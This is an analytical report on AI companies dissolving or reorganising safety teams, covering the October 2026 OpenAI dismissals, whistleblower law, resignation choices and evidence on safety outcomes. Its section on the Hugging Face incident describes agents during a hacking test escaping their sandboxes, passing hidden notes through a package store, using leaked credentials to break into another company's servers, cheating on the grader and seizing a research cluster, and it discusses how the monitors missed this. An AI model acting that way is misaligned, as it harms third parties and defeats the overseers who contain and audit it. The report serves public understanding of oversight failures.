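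The letter gave few details of what its authors had seen. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* placed it in a familiar sequence: a company loses enthusiasm for a safety team, the team's members speak out, and the company responds by dissolving the team in a reorganisation. If that is right, speaking out can hasten a team's dissolution as well as follow it. But the letter cannot have caused the dissolution of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had already happened.

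### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it added that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not describe the violations.

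The three denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter published the day before. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. That fear has proved at least partly wrong, because OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors in November, though the terms were narrower than Altman had pledged.

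Each of the three also gave a separate explanation, as reported by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*:

| | Role | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | OpenAI said, but did not put in writing, that it was the way he communicated with METR |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and had not removed when Wang asked |
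| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring | "Prioritizing safety" over OpenAI's near-term corporate interests |

The first two are accounts of what OpenAI told the researchers. Balesni's is an interpretation of the company's motive.

Reports later in the month said that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* says that OpenAI suspected them of passing on technical information about its models. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side, because many people use them for ordinary privacy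 and they delete the record that could have settled the dispute.

OpenAI had some reason to worry about security when it dismissed the three researchers, because the authorities had already arrested one of its engineers, whom they accused of bugging an executive meeting room. No public evidence connects the researchers to that case. They had, however, repeatedly disagreed with the company as they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). That history makes retaliation plausible, but it doesn't rule out that they broke a rule about confidential material.

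Nobody outside OpenAI and its former staff yet knows what information was shared, whether a manager had approved sharing it, or whether the company has treated similar breaches by other employees the same way. The last question may be the most useful to answer, because a company that overlooks careless disclosures to investors or recruiters but dismisses people for talking to safety researchers is punishing them for more than carelessness. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

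Korbak's case also shows a difficulty for staff who work with embedded assessors. They have to talk to outsiders about unreleased models every day, and whether a disclosure counts as helping an audit or as leaking may depend on one conversation with a manager. A written list of what staff may share, and a rule that the first response to a doubtful disclosure to an assessor is a warning, would protect both staff and the company.

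### What the law protects

Three sets of rules matter most to these employees, and one of them is only a bill.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in Congress in May 2025 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants |
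| Subject | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of EU law |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, Congress or managers | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |

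Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The largest developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses the anonymous channel and report to their directors every quarter. But the law does not list METR or Redwood Research among the recipients of protected reports. Talking to outside safety experts would therefore not be enough alone to protect the three OpenAI researchers under SB 53, though they might have a claim if they had also warned their managers about a catastrophic risk.

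Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill with support from both parties. It would let employees complain to the Department of Labor and then sue, and stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. It does not appear to have become law. The House Democrats were still asking Altman in late October 2026 for a voluntary promise not to fire whistleblowers.

The European rules are the broadest. They protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. Each member state applies them through its own courts, so they help a researcher in Paris much more than one in San Francisco.

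### Nobody left to test for biological risk

Suppose a company in San Francisco disbands its biological testing team. Two members leave, and the company moves a third to a product team. She comes to believe nobody will test whether the next model can help people make biological weapons, and she tells California's attorney general.

If a reorganisation moves a safety employee to a job that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, the company could argue that she is no longer a covered employee. The change she is complaining about might therefore have removed her protection. An older California law, which covers any employee, would still protect her if she reported a suspected violation to the authorities, but only if she had reasonable cause to suspect that the company had broken a law.

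Leaving a post empty is probably not a violation in itself, because SB 53 sets no minimum number of testers. But the company must follow its own framework. If the framework promises biological tests before each major release and the company releases a model without them, a safety employee can report a probable violation. Before the release, she can only predict a violation, but she could still report a specific and substantial danger if she remained a covered employee. "The model gave a working answer in March, and nobody has checked the repair" would describe that danger much better than "nobody is responsible any more".

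Safety staff who object are best protected if they name the promise, the model and the missing test, and if they wait until the company has broken the promise. Unfortunately, this gives them a reason to delay a warning that would be most useful before the launch.

The federal bill would cover her more clearly because it does not depend on her current duties, though she would still need to point to a violation or a specific danger. If she worked in Paris, she could report a suspected breach of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. The missing testers would be evidence of that breach. Going to a journalist first would be risky in either place, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press and, under European law, she would normally need to try the authorities first.

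### Leaving or staying

Safety staff who object can leave or stay and complain, a choice the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave. When they leave, outsiders learn that something is wrong, but the organisation loses the people most likely to fix it.

Resignations can make a safety team less likely to catch a dangerous launch. Suppose five members of the team would oppose such a launch, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the problem. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If three resign, it falls to 51 per cent. The company can hire three replacements, but people who join after a public quarrel may be more comfortable with its approach than those who left.

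Outsiders have nevertheless learned things from departures that they would probably not have learned otherwise. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped expose the exit agreements, and Leike's post led senators to ask about the promised compute. Former staff can also argue for laws their employer opposes. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener that OpenAI's objections to his AI safety bill "do not seem in good faith", according to Fortune (2024). The governor vetoed that bill, but Wiener's next one became SB 53. Former staff may also be more credible outside the company, which was one of Miles Brundage's reasons for leaving (Fortune, 2024).

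Resigning publicly can draw political attention, but Coxon's case also shows its limits. His resignation brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and New York's council speaker asked him to testify. But he had worked on pretraining, not safety, and he mostly warned about the race between companies, which outsiders already knew about. He also gave up whatever influence he had over how Anthropic trained its models. Mrinank Sharma and David Robinson had resigned from safety jobs, but their public statements were also more about culture and general danger than about particular tests.

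On balance, resigning publicly is most valuable when the employee knows a specific fact that others can check, or has already lost any influence inside the company. Leike met both conditions. Someone who still has access to unreleased models and can pause a training run should usually stay, because outsiders don't have that power and a replacement may never use it. If the company fires people who object, this advice no longer holds, because staying gives the employee less influence and more to lose.

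Staff can also speak publicly without leaving. Two current Anthropic employees supported Coxon's warning, and the petition for an international framework came from current staff. Companies would find it much harder to replace several hundred critics at once than to replace one. OpenAI's board faced this problem in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave with Altman.

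## Does breaking up a safety team make a company's models less safe?

No published evidence settles whether breaking up a safety team makes a company's models less safe. Staff who resign from these teams often believe it does, and they may be right. In the best-documented case, at OpenAI in 2026, the security failure began about two months before the July reorganisation, and the company slowed its own research a few weeks after the reorganisation.

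### What would count as evidence

If breaking up a team made a company's models less safe, the same company would have had safer models had it kept the team. Nobody can observe that alternative. Researchers can only compare the company with its own past, or with competitors that kept their teams, and look for signs like these:

| Sign | What would suggest harm | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
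| Testing before launch | Fewer days or testers for each model | Better tools can make a short test as thorough as a long one |
| System cards | Late, thin or missing reports | A company can publish a punctual report on poor tests |
| Commitments | Broken promises from the safety framework | A company can rewrite a promise before it falls due |
| Incidents | More failures, or worse ones | Companies disclose only some of them |
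| Delays | The company stops holding back risky models | Safer models need fewer delays |
| Published research | Fewer safety papers | Papers can appear long after the work |

The timing of events often makes it hard to compare a company's safety work before and after it breaks up a team. OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o in spring 2024, which The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* also covered, took place while the company still had both its Superalignment and Preparedness teams. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, although its Responsible AI teams had by then been part of DeepMind for almost a year. In June 2024 OpenAI published a method for finding concepts inside GPT-4, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike among the authors. The work came from a team OpenAI had just dissolved, so a count of the company's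 papers that summer would include research done before the breakup.

Incident counts depend heavily on what companies admit. According to Nolan (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Incident counts can also include the reorganisations themselves. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry titled *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), so using the monitor to test whether reorganisations lead to incidents would be circular.

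### Why a rise in incidents proves little

Suppose a company dissolves its safety team and its incidents rise from two a year to six. Over the same period, a competitor that kept its team goes from two to five, because both companies' models have become better at breaking into computers. The first company would probably have had about five incidents anyway, so dissolving the team might explain one of the four extra incidents. Even that one could be due to chance, because if incidents are independent, a company that averages five a year will have six or more in about 38 per cent of years.

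In his resignation essay, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), David Robinson argued that failures were growing because AI was becoming more capable. If he is right, a company could keep all its safety teams and still see worse incidents each year.

The effect of breaking up a safety team is hard to measure because only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, and they change many things at once. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI replaced its head of safety systems, removed the head of Preparedness, rewrote its security rules, trained models faster and prepared to sell shares to the public. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes by looking only at OpenAI during that summer.

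A company in a hurry may also dissolve its safety team because it sees the team as a distraction, and cut tests that it would have cut even if it had kept the team. Its model may then be dangerous because the company rushed, rather than because it broke up the team.

Resignations are a weak signal because some staff leave every year even when nothing is wrong. If annual turnover is 15 per cent, a company with 200 safety staff would lose 30 of them a year. Reporters watch OpenAI closely, so many such departures would make the news there. At Meta, outsiders do not know what became of most of the Responsible AI team. Comparing the two companies by news coverage would therefore make OpenAI look worse than it is, or Meta look better.

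### How the models broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed an unusually automated attack on its systems, which it had reported to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest dated account.

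OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents could install software through an internal package store, and during training in May they found two unintended uses for it. They could exchange messages by leaving files there, and they could make the store fetch pages from the internet for them.

In ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions elsewhere. On 10 July one of them shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed online. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers.

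Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check their method. Some agents that came across the message board refused to take part. The others obtained a limited amount of private data, but OpenAI's customers were not affected.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test to measure the most the models could do. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with. OpenAI's automated monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but not the original test.

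The intrusion is therefore hard to interpret in a count of incidents. It happened during a dangerous-capability evaluation, which is the kind of work safety teams exist to do, and a company that never tested its models for hacking would not have had it.

### What the order of events can show

| 2026 | What the models did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| March | | Sam Altman hands oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the head of research |
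| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note in the package store | |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet | An internal team notices this and the notes |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store | |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload the store, then rebuild their message board | Security staff rebuild the store; the leaders of the response do not know that it held a message board |
| By 10 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials | Chen puts the safety teams under Mia Glaese; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, is leaving |
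| 11–13 July | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19–21 July | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, trace the attack and disclose it |
| End of July | | Preparedness loses its head |
| 7 August | Astra, an unreleased model, does very well in hacking tests | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that lacks stronger security |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces that it has slowed its training of new models |

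These dates rule out the July reorganisation as the cause of the intrusion. When Zeff reported Chen's memo on 10 July, agents had already been leaving one another notes for two months. The two employees who warned executives about the tests did so months before the models went rogue, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

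A weaker accusation, that reorganising led people to miss warnings, could still be true. Safety had already moved under the head of research in March, two months before the first note. In July, managers who were changing jobs may have paid less attention to a strange failure in a package store. Axios, citing Wired, said the messy reorganisation of the alignment teams was under way just as the models' escapes came to light. But nobody has shown that either change caused a particular person to miss a particular warning.

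The failure in May partly supports Chen's case for the reorganisation. The internal team that saw the notes and the internet access did not get its information to the leaders who handled the July outage. Chen had complained of this sort of problem in the memo, and closer contact between teams might have helped. It would have made less difference to the two employees' warning, which did reach the executives.

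Defenders of OpenAI can point to its announcement on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Some news reports said that Astra had reached the threshold, but OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out.

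OpenAI said it would slow down work on Astra because the framework requires safeguards even during development at that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitors to all tests and reinforcement learning in which its most capable models used tools. The monitors used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models they monitored, a figure unrelated to the 20 per cent that OpenAI promised in 2023.

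OpenAI showed more restraint in the weeks after Preparedness lost its leader than at any earlier time on record, but that doesn't mean the loss was harmless. Preparedness had already spent more than two years building the thresholds and tests that caught Astra, and its specialists still worked at OpenAI. If losing a leader weakens a team, the effect is more likely to appear a year later, when the tests need replacing, than in the first week of August.

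OpenAI also had reason for caution that August because its models had just attacked another company. It gave both the intrusion and Astra as reasons for the slowdown. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee may have made it, since it was overseeing the review of the intrusion and, according to OpenAI (2026), receiving regular briefings on the new security controls.

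The record on keeping commitments is just as hard to interpret. In July, outside experts said that the models behind the intrusion might already have been in the category that required a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. If they were right, OpenAI missed its own threshold while Preparedness had a head and acted on it after that person had left the role. But they may have been wrong, because Hugging Face's servers do not clearly fit the definition's phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems".

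Better monitoring would probably have stopped the intrusion however OpenAI was organised. The company estimates that its newer monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day early, which may be somewhat optimistic because it made the estimate after studying the attack. The estimate still points to the most specific explanation available, a decision about which tests to monitor. Who made that decision, and whether anyone on a safety team objected, is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report included none of its employees' reasoning. That reasoning is the evidence that would show whether the way the company was organised contributed to the intrusion.

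### Grades, papers and headcounts

Independent measures could in principle show whether companies get worse after they break up a team. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The panel uses public documents and a survey that companies may decline to answer. The overall grades in the first three editions were:

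| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

OpenAI's grade rose in both later editions, although it had dissolved two safety teams in 2024 and left Preparedness without a named head for most of 2025. This is weak evidence that the teams made little difference, because the grades mostly depend on what companies publish. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI got credit for being the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which doesn't show whether employees feel safe using it. The institute also changed its indicators between editions, from 42 in the first to 35 in the third, so part of any rise may come from the new list. All three editions came out before the reorganisations of 2026.

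Counts of safety papers are even less useful. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for every relevant paper that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted the 80 they found into nine kinds of research. This shows what the companies chose to work on, but the period ends only two months after Superalignment did, and a count gives minor and important papers the same weight. It also leaves out research that companies use but keep secret, which may be a growing share now that they worry about helping competitors.

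Headcounts for OpenAI differ mainly because people define safety work differently. Fortune (2024) reported that dozens of people still worked on safety after the departures of May 2024. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Zico Kolter's figure of about 200 in May 2026 also included people working on the safety of current products. Most of the apparent twelvefold growth between Kokotajlo's figure and Kolter's could come from this change of definition. Even a consistent count wouldn't show whether the staff had enough chips or whether anybody acted on their findings.

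### Sixteen reorganisations on six points

Another approach is to look at what usually happens to safety staff when a company reorganises them. The table covers 16 cases from 2020 to 2026 and compares each team, or its work, shortly before and after the change. A reporting line counts as worse if staff lost their route to senior decision-makers or began reporting to someone who also has to deliver products or better models. Access counts as better if staff moved closer to the people building the models. This is a lenient test, because nobody has confirmed that these staff saw models earlier.

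| Case | Headcount | Compute and budget | Reporting line | Access to unreleased models | Release authority | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI, 2020–21 | Worse | Unknown | Better | Unknown | Unknown | Worse |
| Google, Responsible Innovation, 2022–24 | Same | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google, Responsible AI to DeepMind, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Better | Unknown | Unknown |
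| Google DeepMind, AGI safety and alignment, 2023–24 | Better | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google, AI responsibility to Global Affairs, 2026 | Same | Unknown | Worse | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, 2022–23 | Worse | Unknown | Worse | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics, 2022 | Worse | Unknown | Worse | Unknown | Unknown | Worse |
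| Meta, Responsible AI, 2023 | Worse | Unknown | Worse | Better | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta, risk reviewers, 2025 | Worse | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Worse | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2024 | Worse | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, 2024 | Worse | Unknown | Worse | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
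| OpenAI, safety teams under research, 2026 | Unknown | Better | Worse | Unknown | Better | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, 2026 | Same | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI, safety staff, 2025–26 | Worse | Unknown | Unknown | Worse | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, transfers to safety, 2026 | Better | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Same | Unknown |

Of the 96 entries, 67 are unknown, 18 are worse, seven are better and four are the same. Safety staff therefore seem to lose more often than they gain, but gains and losses would be equal if just 11 of the unknown entries, about one in six, turned out to be better and the rest showed no change. Two of the seven gains, OpenAI's extra computing power for monitoring and its staff's new authority to pause a run, followed the Hugging Face intrusion and were probably due more to that than to the reorganisation.

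Some columns are much more reliable than others. Reporting lines got worse in six cases and better in one, with nine unknown, so the pattern would disappear if five of the unknown cases were improvements. Headcount fell in eight cases and rose in two, with only three unknown, so filling those in could not reverse the result. But headcount is the weakest indicator of how much testing a team can do. Compute matters much more, and 15 of its 16 entries are unknown.

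Selection bias is a bigger problem than the gaps in the cases. Reporters write about safety teams that lose people but rarely about ones that grow from 20 to 30. Six unreported cases of growth would be enough to balance the headcount column, and there may well have been that many, given how fast the industry has expanded.

The table also describes the working conditions of safety staff, not the safety of the models. Nobody has published results for any of the 16 cases that measure the models' safety the same way before and after. xAI comes closest, because one worker estimated how often Grok agreed to undress people in photographs, but that was months before the senior safety staff left, and nobody made a matching estimate afterwards.
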